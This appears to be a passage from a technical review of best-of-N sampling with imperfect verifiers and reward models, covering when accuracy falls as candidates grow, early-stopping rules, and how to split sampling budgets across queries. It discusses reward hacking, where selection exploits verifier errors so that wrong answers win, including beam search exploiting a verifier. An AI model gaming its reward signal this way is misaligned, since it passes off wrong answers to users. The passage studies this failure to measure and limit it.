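The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 pairings and 9.24 points over the six failing pairings. The gains in those six pairings account for the whole overall improvement.

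More than four-fifths of the gain came from the four reward models with a best N of 1. A cap of one candidate means submitting the first answer unchecked, so this part of the gain came from not using the verifier. Accuracy rose and then fell only with Eurus-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B, where stopping at the peak gained 5.9 and 3.9 points respectively. The 3.9-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

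Soft best-of-N, applied to score ranks and tuned on the same labelled halves, did almost as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.16 points in the six failing pairings. Both methods use one rule for each pairing, so the experiment doesn't measure what a separate limit for each query could add.

### Ten thousand responses per problem

Brown and colleagues tested much larger budgets in 2024. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, they found that coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from majority vote or reward-model selection was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra candidates contained many more correct answers, but the selectors rarely found them, so accuracy levelled off but did not fall.

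Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' stored responses with six newer reward models chosen from the top of a ranking. The data cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, with 10,000 responses per pair.

Their summary of the scores covers 18 settings, with three combinations of dataset and generator for each of six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 settings, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both conditions held for 71% of individual problems. If the scores were Gaussian, accuracy would eventually fall on all of those problems.

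That 71% probably overstates the danger, because a large variance can come from low scores, which best-of-N ignores. In ten of the twelve settings with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of wrong answers extended further below their average than above it, so some of the extra variance came from very low scores. The Gaussian model also fits poorly in many cases. For wrong MATH answers by Pythia-12B, an older generator, it passed a test of fit on only 9% to 45% of problems, depending on which of the four Skywork reward models supplied the scores.

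Average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 candidates for the four reward models in the table. The second row for each model gives the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | Problems | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | All | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| | Hacking | 15.8% | 16.3% | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | All | 33.1% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
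| | Hacking | 25.2% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | All | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| | Hacking | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | All | 31.5% | 33.0% | 33.7% | 34.3% |
| | Hacking | 19.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.7% |

The steep drop at the right of the table is hard to interpret. Yano and colleagues estimated accuracy by repeatedly drawing N responses from the same pool of 10,000. A draw of 8,192 includes the pool's highest-scoring response 56% of the time if a draw can repeat responses, and 82% of the time if it can't. The estimate for each problem therefore depends heavily on whether that one response is correct.

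Suppose 90% of the highest-scoring responses to a problem are correct. One pool in ten would still have a wrong response at the top, and the problem's measured accuracy would collapse at 8,192 even though the verifier is usually right. A classification based on how each problem's curve ends will include some of these unlucky pools. The averages over all problems don't have this bias, because lucky and unlucky pools balance out.

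### Why the two studies leave different impressions

Gui and colleagues call failures at the top of the score range rare, while Yano and colleagues write that reward hacking may be frequent in practice. Much of the difference comes from the budgets. Even on the problems classed as hacking, going from 32 to 256 candidates left accuracy about the same or slightly higher for three reward models and lowered it by one point for the fourth. Most of the loss came after 1,024 candidates, so an experiment that stopped at 32 or 256 would have shown little of it.

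The studies also group their results differently. Gui and colleagues average over hundreds of prompts, which can hide falls in accuracy on some of them. Yano and colleagues report separately on the problems where accuracy fell, which shows the harm but overstates it if those problems were selected partly by chance. Gui and colleagues found no clear fall in average mathematics accuracy when the reward model was given the question. Yano and colleagues, who tested far larger budgets, report that accuracy fell in some of their mathematics settings.

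How often accuracy falls also depends on the reward model. Most of the 13 that Gui and colleagues tested did well outside programming, and Yano and colleagues used only highly ranked ones. With weaker models, accuracy can start to fall after fewer candidates, as it did with the small reward model OASST in Yu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K. Programming may also be an exception in Yano and colleagues' data, because the table averages it with mathematics, which could hide a failure confined to code.

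All of these candidates came from models that are now well behind the best, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gui and colleagues' results depended on the generator, so it is risky to assume that the same turning points apply to newer models.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Under pass-or-fail selection, accuracy can't fall as N grows, but the system can still become less useful if wrong answers do damage. Stroebl and colleagues measured this with programs for HumanEval, using the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to determine whether accepted programs were correct.

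They generated 200 programs per task with each model and simulated a system that submits the first program to pass within K attempts. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in different orders, and did not deduct points for computation.

With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was at most five for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best K was zero. The best K was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for other models, especially with small penalties, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

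Later attempts are worth less, as they are with a fixed bar, because late acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose the pass rate is 50% on half of the tasks and 1% on the other half. The tests accept every correct program and 3% of wrong ones, and a wrong submission loses 4 points. The average reward per task is 0.17 with one attempt and peaks at 0.22 with three. It falls below zero by ten attempts, because nearly all the new acceptances are on the hard tasks, where three in four accepted programs are wrong.

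The best K is small here because all tasks share one limit. On any single task in the example, the expected value of another attempt is either always positive or always negative, so the best policy is either to continue until the tests accept a program or not to try at all. A system that could tell the two kinds of task apart would earn 0.43, nearly twice as much as with the best shared limit.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Across several model families, this share fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose, and tasks with poor tests accounted for most of this relationship.

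This is compatible with Iyengar's result that the HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's were correct, and the tests accepted every correct program, precision would be 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

Stroebl and colleagues found ordinary bugs in a sample of the wrongly accepted programs. One program converted decimal numbers to whole numbers, an error the original tests never checked for. Another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. The wrongly accepted programs also followed formatting and naming instructions less closely than correct ones.

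### Tests written by current coding agents

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, which a coding agent in everyday use rarely has. The error rates that Lu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues measured for agent-written tests make it possible to repeat the calculation for recent models. If a correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, submitting accepted candidates is worthwhile on average only when the pass rate is above

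c × f / (τ + c × f),

where τ is the true-acceptance rate and f is the false-acceptance rate. The table gives this minimum pass rate for tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra.

| Points lost for a wrong submission | Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol | Verifiers by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 7% |
| 4 | 48% | 24% |
| 8 | 65% | 39% |

The true minimums may be somewhat lower, because both teams' results give only upper limits on false acceptance. Even so, with a 4-point penalty, an agent that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's tests could lose points by attempting tasks it solves less than half the time. More attempts would produce more submissions on those tasks, but the same share would be wrong.

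The calculation assumes that the tests are equally reliable on every task, which is optimistic for difficult ones. If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, it may misread the task the same way in both, and the incorrect program will then pass.

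## Whether the fall can be predicted for one query without labels

A system could set a better limit for each query if it could detect, while sampling, that it had passed that query's turning point. Without labels, it would have to find the turning point from the scores of the same verifier that causes the fall.

### Flaws at scores the system rarely reaches

Suppose two verifiers have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction d of the score range. With N candidates, there is a probability of (1 − d)^N that all of them rank below that top fraction. In that case the submitted candidate has the same expected value under both verifiers. In every other case the two expected values differ by at most 1, if a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Gui and colleagues conclude that the best-of-N accuracies differ by at most

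1 − (1 − d)^N,

which is never more than N × d.

| Candidates | Largest effect of a flaw in the top 1% | Largest effect of a flaw in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 1 point |
| 32 | 28 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 63 points | 10 points |
| 300 | 95 points | 26 points |

Most flaws do less damage than this. If 20% of the candidates in the top 1% are correct instead of 60%, accuracy is 4 points lower with ten candidates and 25 points lower with 100. The standard error on a labelled test of 500 questions is about two points, so a trial with ten candidates could easily miss the flaw.

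The bound is also reassuring, because a flaw too rare to show up with N candidates is too rare to do much harm with N. A team that has measured accuracy at 32 candidates can keep using 32. Moving to a larger N is risky, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test removes this risk. However many candidates a team tests, some other calibration curve would have given nearly the same results but would return accuracy to that of a random pick at some larger N.

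### Extrapolating from small budgets

Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for taking the first candidate that scores above a bar. Suppose a team knows the exact accuracy for every bar up to the 95th percentile, where finding a candidate above the bar takes 20 draws on average. The team then knows what share of the top 5% of candidates are correct, but not how the correct ones rank within that 5%. As the bar rises further, accuracy could therefore climb to 100% if correct candidates have the highest scores, or fall to zero if wrong ones do.

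The range is narrower if the team also knows that a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness. Accuracy then can't fall, but it could stay the same or rise as high as 100%.

Dorner and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-N and illustrate the problem with a GSM8K question answered by Qwen3-1.7B. Verifiers that gave similar accuracy with few draws gave very different accuracy with many. In one of their simulations, the verifier that improved accuracy faster at first soon stalled, and the slower one overtook it.

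These results assume that the team knows the accuracy at small budgets exactly, which takes labels. A system that has only scores knows less.

### Scores alone against labels

Gui and colleagues split each of their 65 pairings of task and reward model into halves, giving 130 cases, and compared predictors that use labels with predictors that don't. In nine cases, a cap chosen on one half clearly raised accuracy on the other. The table shows how well three measurements from the half used to choose the cap identified those nine cases. AUC is the chance that a case where the cap helped gets a higher risk rating than one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

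| Warning sign | Uses labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four responses correct less often than average | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

The spread of the scores predicted the fall no better than guessing. The difference between the two measures that used labels could be due to chance, so having labels mattered far more than how the team summarized them.

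Score spread does not predict the fall. The chance that a candidate is correct depends on how common its score is among correct answers compared with wrong ones, and the overall distribution mixes the two. A long upper tail may consist of excellent answers or badly overrated ones.

The labelled measures identified risky pairings from hundreds of prompts, which is easier than identifying a single risky query. They also predicted the size of the gain poorly, with a rank correlation of about 0.25.

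### The tail-tension rule

The spread of the highest scores is a crude measure, and a rule that models the whole distribution might do better. Yano and colleagues propose one that works on a single query without labels, called *tail-tension early stopping*:

1. Draw 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the group with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
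4. If the lower group has the wider spread, calculate the crossover, the number of candidates at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one.
5. Stop if the system has already drawn that many candidates. Otherwise draw another and return to step 2.

When the system stops or runs out of budget, it submits its highest-scoring candidate. Yano and colleagues chose the minimum of 32 candidates because their approximation for the highest score is still off by 3–4% at that point. With this minimum, the rule can't help when accuracy peaks after a handful of candidates, as it did for Eurus-7B on Python exercises.

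They tested the rule on the stored pools of 10,000 responses. The table compares it with ordinary best-of-N at two planned budgets. The "hacking" rows cover the problems they classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | Problems | Best-of-1,024 | With the rule | Best-of-8,192 | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | All | 36.1% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| | Hacking | 15.1% | 15.6% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
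| Skywork Qwen3-4B | All | 36.5% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| | Hacking | 25.6% | 26.0% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | All | 37.9% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| | Hacking | 15.3% | 15.6% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | All | 33.7% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| | Hacking | 16.4% | 17.7% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

On the problems where accuracy fell, the rule helped with all four reward models, but at 8,192 candidates it recovered only between a quarter and a half of the accuracy best-of-N had lost since 256 candidates. It also beat best-of-N on such problems with a fifth reward model, RAMO, for which falls were especially common. On problems where accuracy kept rising, stopping early could only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged.

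The rule's main benefit was that it generated fewer candidates, saving 18–28% at a planned budget of 1,024 and 21–32% at 8,192. A smaller fixed N would also save candidates, though. Interpolation between the measured budgets puts a fixed N with the same average number of candidates within 0.2 points of the rule at 1,024. At 8,192 the rule is ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points for the Skywork models and 0.8 for RM-RB2. So the rule has a real advantage over a fixed N, but it is small until the budget reaches thousands of candidates.

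Yano and colleagues also compared their rule, tail tension, with five versions of the stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues, which treats the score as the payoff. At an average of 32 candidates, the accuracies of all six were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At an average of 1,024, tail tension reached 33.9% and the best of the others 32.2%. The version with a 99% target acceptance rate reached 32.6% at an average of 128 candidates, but became slightly less accurate as it searched longer for high scores.

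### When the confident answers are wrong

The rule depends most on its third step, which assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. The earlier example had two equally large groups of candidates, whose scores average 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Suppose the higher-scoring group is correct on query A. On query B, the higher-scoring group shares a tempting mistake that produces tidy-looking answers, while the correct answers use unusual methods and get scattered scores. The two queries have identical score distributions, but their best-of-N accuracy moves in opposite directions as N grows.

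| Candidates | Query A: higher group correct | Query B: higher group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 32 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 45% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 79% |

If the fit is accurate, the estimated crossover is about 7 on both queries, so the rule stops at its minimum of 32. Compared with a budget of 1,000, stopping there gains 35 points on query A and loses 35 on query B. No rule that uses only the scores could distinguish the two queries.

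If the wrong answers' scores have both the higher average and the wider spread, the rule never stops before the budget runs out, even though accuracy falls from the second candidate on.

Yano and colleagues used labels to check how often the assumption fails. Wrong answers had the higher average on 11% of problems. On 1.4%, they had the higher average and the correct answers had the wider spread, as on query B. Requiring the averages to differ by at least 1 reduces this share from 1.4% to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of problems where the rule could help from 71% to 57%. The threshold of 1 is hard to transfer between reward models because they use different scales. On MATH problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap between correct and wrong answers averaged about 7 points for one Skywork model and 0.9 for RM-RB2.

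These failure rates come from highly ranked reward models. The assumption would probably fail much more often with reward models like the four that usually ranked wrong Python programs above correct ones. A team needs some labelled data to know which kind of verifier it has, even if the rule uses none.

The failure rates are also calculated from the true groups of correct and wrong answers, which the rule has to infer. In the example, the two groups overlap so much that the scores form a single hump. Even if the system could sort 32 candidates perfectly into two groups of 16, the estimated difference in spread would have a standard error of about 0.33, and the true difference is only 0.5. An error of that size in one direction puts the crossover at 2 candidates, and in the other direction at more than a million. The rule repeats this calculation after every draw and stops the first time the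 estimate is low enough, so there are many chances for noise to end the search.

The rule also assumes Gaussian tails, so it can be wrong when very low scores, which don't affect best-of-N's choice, widen the spread of the wrong answers' scores. On the MATH problems, RM-RB2's scores for wrong answers had a lower tail about one and a half times as long as the upper one. The reported averages and variances would put the crossover there at about 13 candidates, but this reward model's average accuracy across all the datasets was still rising at 8,192 candidates.

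### Labels from other queries

A team could label candidates for some queries and use those labels to interpret the scores on new ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.59 between a task's average score and its pass rate. The average score can therefore help a system recognize an easy task, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring patch is good.

Pooling labels across tasks can also make a verifier look better than it is. In the same data, a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, and 75% when they came from the same task. Best-of-N only compares candidates for the same task, so Iyengar gives each task its own score level before estimating how correct and wrong patches differ.

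Even a well-chosen threshold may not be enough. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested a rule that stops once the margin in favour of an answer is large enough. On hard problems, one version reached 46.9% accuracy with an average of five candidates, while always generating four reached 50.7%. Even with the best thresholds, chosen with full knowledge of the outcomes, the rule needed an average of 10.6 candidates to stay within one point of a fixed 16 in every domain, so better tuning could save at most about a third of the candidates.

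### A second verifier or a few expensive checks

A second verifier could reveal a turning point without any labels if its errors were independent of the first verifier's scores. Suppose it accepts a share τ of correct candidates and a share f of wrong ones, whatever the first verifier's score. It then accepts the winner of best-of-N with probability

f + (τ − f) × accuracy.

If τ is larger than f, this acceptance rate peaks at the same N as accuracy. The team doesn't need to know the value of τ or f.

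Under the invented verifier, the top 5% of candidates are correct 20% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest of the upper half. A second verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of incorrect ones would accept 42% of the top group and 66% of the rest. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 17 candidates from the top 5%, or 340 draws, which is far too many for a query whose accuracy peaks at four draws. A team could instead pool the results over many queries, which would warn it about the verifier but not about a particular query.

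The signal can reverse if both verifiers make the same mistakes. If the second verifier accepts 90% of the polished wrong answers, it accepts 90% of the top group, which then looks like the best part of the score range. Another judge would be a poor second verifier for Iyengar's data, where many wrong answers got past most of the eight judges. A verifier that works differently, such as one that runs the program instead of reading it, is more likely to make different mistakes.

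Expensive but exact checks, such as review by an expert, are more useful for choosing an answer than for finding the turning point. With 64 candidates from the invented verifier, the top-scoring candidate is correct 22% of the time. Checking the top three and submitting one that passes gives a correct answer 61% of the time. Checking three random candidates instead would raise this to 70%, because the top scores are misleading.

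The checks also provide a few labels for the query. The chance that all three top candidates fail is 39% with this verifier, but would be only 6% if its top candidates were correct as often as the rest of the upper half. Three failures therefore suggest that the top scores are unreliable, but they could also mean that the query is hard. The system should check some lower-scoring candidates before deciding which is more likely.

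## Whether hard queries should get more attempts

Systems that adjust the number of candidates to the query often generate the most for hard queries. Some do so by design, while others sample until the verifier accepts a candidate, which takes more attempts when correct candidates are rare. Extra attempts on a hard query can be worthwhile, but they can also waste compute. They also give an imperfect verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer when the system would otherwise have given none.

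### The value of one more attempt

Suppose first that the verifier is perfect, so one correct candidate is enough to solve a query. If the pass rate is p, the first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Another attempt helps only if they all failed and it succeeds, so its value is

p(1 − p)^k.

This value is low on very hard queries because the new attempt will probably fail, and low on easy ones because an earlier attempt has probably succeeded. It peaks at p = 1 / (k + 1), where its slope with respect to p, (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − (k + 1)p), is zero. After three attempts, for example, a fourth adds the most at a pass rate of 25%, where it raises the chance of success by 10.5 percentage points. It adds 1 point at a pass rate of 1% and 0.1 points at 90%.

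Each attempt on a query adds less than the one before, so the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts is to assign them one at a time, each to the query where it adds the most. The table applies this rule to five queries.

| Pass rate | Attempts when the average is 2 | When the average is 10 | When the average is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 20% | 5 | 13 | 30 |
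| 5% | 0 | 29 | 101 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 354 |

When the budget averages two attempts per query, the two hardest queries get none. The system solves 2.5 of the five queries on average, compared with 2.2 if it splits the attempts equally. The hardest query gets the most attempts only at the largest budget.

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae gives a formula for this allocation, which is closely related to search theory from the 1950s. The best number of attempts is about ln(r / λ) / r, where r = −ln(1 − p), or zero if r is below the cut-off λ. A larger budget lowers the cut-off. Queries just above the cut-off get few attempts, those with r about 2.7 times the cut-off get the most, and easier ones get fewer.

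### Two papers from 2024

Much of the later work on allocation builds on two papers. In one of them, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 samples. They gave every problem the same budget and varied only how it was used. The methods included drawing independent solutions, having the model revise its own answer, and *beam search*, which builds solutions step by step and keeps the partial ones that a verifier scores highest. They chose the best method for each level on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

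Matching the method to the difficulty gave the same accuracy as best-of-N with up to four times less compute, such as 64 samples instead of 256. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples used to measure the difficulty. On the hardest level, no search method made much progress at any budget. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to beam search exploiting the verifier. Searching too hard can therefore reduce accuracy on easy queries, even if the verifier judges most of their candidates correctly.

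In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) varied the number of samples per query. They trained a small network to predict, from the model's internal representation of a query, how much each further sample would add. The system then allocated samples greedily, as in the table, and could give a query no samples and answer "I don't know".

On mathematics problems, with a perfect verifier and an average of eight or more samples, this matched equal allocation with 25–50% less compute. On ordinary chat requests, the saving was at most 10%.

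The results on programming were mixed, because the model never solved half of the problems. At larger budgets, one version of the method did worse than equal allocation. If the network predicts a pass rate of 1% for a problem whose true rate is zero, the method may waste a large share of the budget on it. In the table, a query with a predicted pass rate of 1% takes 354 of the 500 attempts at the largest budget. A second version avoided this by grouping queries with similar predictions and giving each group one budget.

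### Newer methods for dividing a budget

In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) choose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples for each training question, whichever gives the highest accuracy after subtracting a penalty for each sample. A larger penalty reduces the total number of samples, so they can search for the penalty that meets the budget. They then train a classifier to predict the chosen number from features that take little compute to obtain, such as the length of the question.

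They tested this with majority voting on 200 MATH questions. The table gives accuracy for a budget of three samples per question.

| Model | Fixed number | Random numbers | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 53.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.4% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 51.5% | 55.4% |

The learned allocation beat a fixed number of samples by 5 to 6 points, but the comparison is uneven. The fixed rule used only two samples because three wasn't an option. Two votes either agree or tie, so voting over two samples is no more accurate than taking a single answer. The learned allocation also beat random allocation, which used nearly three samples on average, by about 4 points.

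Even this gain may be overstated. The learned accuracies varied by only about 0.1 points between three random splits of the data. Accuracy on a test set of 40 questions would normally vary by several points, so the figures probably include questions from the training set.

Zhai and colleagues calculated the best allocation from the measured accuracies, and it followed the pattern the formula predicts. Easy and intractable questions got one sample each, and questions of medium difficulty got the most.

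Nguyen's method draws two candidates per question, then draws the rest for questions where the first two disagree. At four samples per question, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across five models and five benchmarks. At 16 samples, no gain was statistically significant. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling a question once the leading answer will probably stay in the lead, did slightly better than Nguyen's method on the two largest models when tuned to the same average number of samples.

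On MATH-500, Nguyen's method gave the hardest problems the most samples, but those problems didn't gain the most. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, problems at the hardest level got 4.8 samples each and gained 1.5 points. Those at the second-easiest level got 3.3 each, fewer than under equal allocation, and gained 3.4 points. Disagreement is ambiguous, since two different answers can mean that the model sometimes gets the question right or that it is guessing.

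A system can also estimate the pass rate before generating any candidates. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both asking the model how confident it is and training a simple predictor on its internal activations. Both methods allocated attempts better than an equal split did. On MATH-500, the trained predictor's typical error was between 15 and 22 percentage points, depending on the model. That is accurate enough to distinguish an easy problem from a moderately hard one, but not a pass rate of 1% from zero.

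When the verifier gives a graded score, a promising query is one where more candidates are likely to raise the top score. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) estimates each query's score distribution from a first round of candidates, then spends the rest of the budget where the expected increase in the top score is largest. This was competitive with splitting a 20% larger budget equally across queries. But the paper measured success by the score, and widely spread top scores on a query may just reflect large verifier errors.

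### Why favouring hard queries fails on hard workloads

Bae tested how much a rule that favours hard queries can gain, using stored answers from public collections, including that of Brown and colleagues. Each rule fixed the number of attempts for each problem in advance, with an average of 16 per problem. The rules used the true pass rates, so poor estimates of difficulty couldn't explain a failure. The best published rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The table shows the possible gain over equal allocation and the share of it that this rule achieved.

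| Workload | Average pass rate | Possible gain (points) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% |

A 95% chance of success takes 14 attempts when the pass rate is 20% and 299 when it is 1%. On a hard workload, most problems reach the cap, so the rule splits attempts almost equally. Another published approach gave the hardest third of problems about twice as many attempts as the easiest third. It did worse than an equal split on most of the hard workloads because it moved attempts to problems the model almost never solves.

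The result depends on the budget as well as the pass rate. In Bae's tests, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when the average number of attempts multiplied by the average pass rate was 4 or more, but at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. At least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey give the hardest queries the most attempts, but several tested this mainly at budgets where it works well.

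### What the system knows about each query

When a verifier can confirm success, the system can make one attempt at a time and stop working on a query once it is solved. If the system has no information that distinguishes the queries, the best policy is *round-robin*, which gives every unsolved query one attempt in turn.

To do better, the system needs information about which queries it can solve. Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, these records came from the larger Pythia-6.9B. The system used *Thompson sampling*, which draws a pass rate for each query from that query's current distribution of plausible rates and attempts the query with the highest draw. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27% of the problems, compared with 14% for round-robin. Two other policies gained about as much with the same records, but none of the three gained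 more than 0.3 points without the records.

The gain from Thompson sampling depends on accurate records. When Bae added noise to the records, the gain disappeared once their rank correlation with the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of the problems from their text, but these ratings correlated at only 0.36–0.40 with the Pythia models' pass rates, and using them gained at most 1.7 points. The ratings correlated much better with Llama-3-70B's pass rates, at about 0.8, so strong models seem able to predict which problems are hard for other strong models.

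Using past results to allocate attempts can also lower the solve rate on an easy workload. A small Qwen mathematics model solved 91.0% of a set of problems under round-robin, and using a larger model's records lowered this by 4.2 points. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement was in the few hard problems, and relying on the imperfect records led to fewer attempts on them. Giving the records less weight removed the loss.

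This method suits repeated queries, such as benchmark problems and regression tests, because it needs past results, which a new user's question doesn't have. The experiments covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Bae leaves open whether frontier models would gain as much.

The gain also nearly disappears if the verifier accepts even a small share of wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of problems Thompson sampling solved minus the percentage round-robin solved, with 16 attempts per problem.

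| Workload | No errors | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 2% accepted | 5% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

At a false-acceptance rate of 5%, the verifier accepts a wrong answer to a hopeless query after 20 attempts on average. The system then stops working on that query and is left with a wrong answer. Even round-robin therefore soon drops the hopeless queries and has more attempts for the others, so knowing which queries to avoid no longer saves many attempts. False rejections did much less harm, and the gain remained when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers.

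Learned verifiers can do far worse. On hard GPQA questions, Bae set one reward model's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 5% of wrong answers. With an average of two attempts per question, round-robin solved 1.0% of the questions and accepted wrong answers on 7.8%.

### Giving up after repeated rejections

Persisting with a hopeless query wastes compute, and with an imperfect verifier it may also lead the system to submit a wrong answer, so it matters whether a run of rejections is due to bad luck or a hard query.

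Suppose half of the queries have a pass rate of 50% and half have a pass rate of 1%, and the system can't tell them apart in advance. The verifier accepts every correct candidate and 10% of wrong ones. The system submits the first accepted candidate, earning 1 point if correct and losing 1 if wrong. Giving up scores 0, and there is no penalty for generating more candidates.

The verifier accepts 55% of candidates for an easy query but only 10.9% for a hard one. Each rejection therefore roughly halves the odds that the query is easy. After m rejections, the chance that the next accepted candidate is correct is

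(0.5 × 0.45^m + 0.01 × 0.891^m) / (0.55 × 0.45^m + 0.109 × 0.891^m),

where 0.45 and 0.891 are the rejection rates for easy and hard queries.

| Rejections so far | Chance that the query is easy | Chance that the next accepted candidate is correct | Average points if the limit is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 77% | 0 |
| 1 | 34% | 68% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 11% | 41% | 0.25 |
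| 4 | 6% | 29% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.13 |

An error loses as many points as a success earns, so an accepted candidate is worth submitting only if it is more likely right than wrong. The system should therefore give up after three rejections, because the next accepted candidate would probably be wrong, and the chance of being right keeps falling with each further rejection. This limit applies even if compute is free. If each draw deducted more than about 0.02 points, the system should give up after two.

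This rule is best only if the system must submit the first accepted candidate. If extra draws carry no penalty, it can do better by continuing after an acceptance, because the share of accepted candidates helps it tell which kind of query it has and decide whether to answer. For example, it could draw ten candidates and submit an accepted one only if the verifier accepts at least three. This earns 0.36 points on average instead of 0.25. With unlimited draws, the system could identify every easy query and earn 0.41.

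The result also depends on the option to abstain. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, the system should never give up, because even a hard query has some chance of success. Most of its answers to hard queries would then be wrong, as with a fixed bar. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, a submission is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. The first accepted candidate is never that likely to be correct, so a system that has to submit it shouldn't try at all. A system that can keep drawing candidates could still identify and answer the easy queries, since 91% of their accepted candidates are correct.

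### When some mistakes cost more than others

Errors can also do more harm on some queries than on others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that might make a mistake in documentation or in moving a database. A benchmark counts each mistake as one failure, but the second can corrupt data that takes weeks to recover.

If each query can get either a cheap or an expensive treatment, the system should upgrade those with the largest value of

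cost of failure × increase in the chance of success.

Difficulty is a poor guide to the second factor. On SWE-bench Lite, He and colleagues measured how much more often strong systems solved each issue than weak systems did. This gain was smaller on harder issues (rank correlation −0.78), because strong systems also failed on many of the hardest ones. Neither language models nor trained predictors could reliably forecast the gain from an issue's text.

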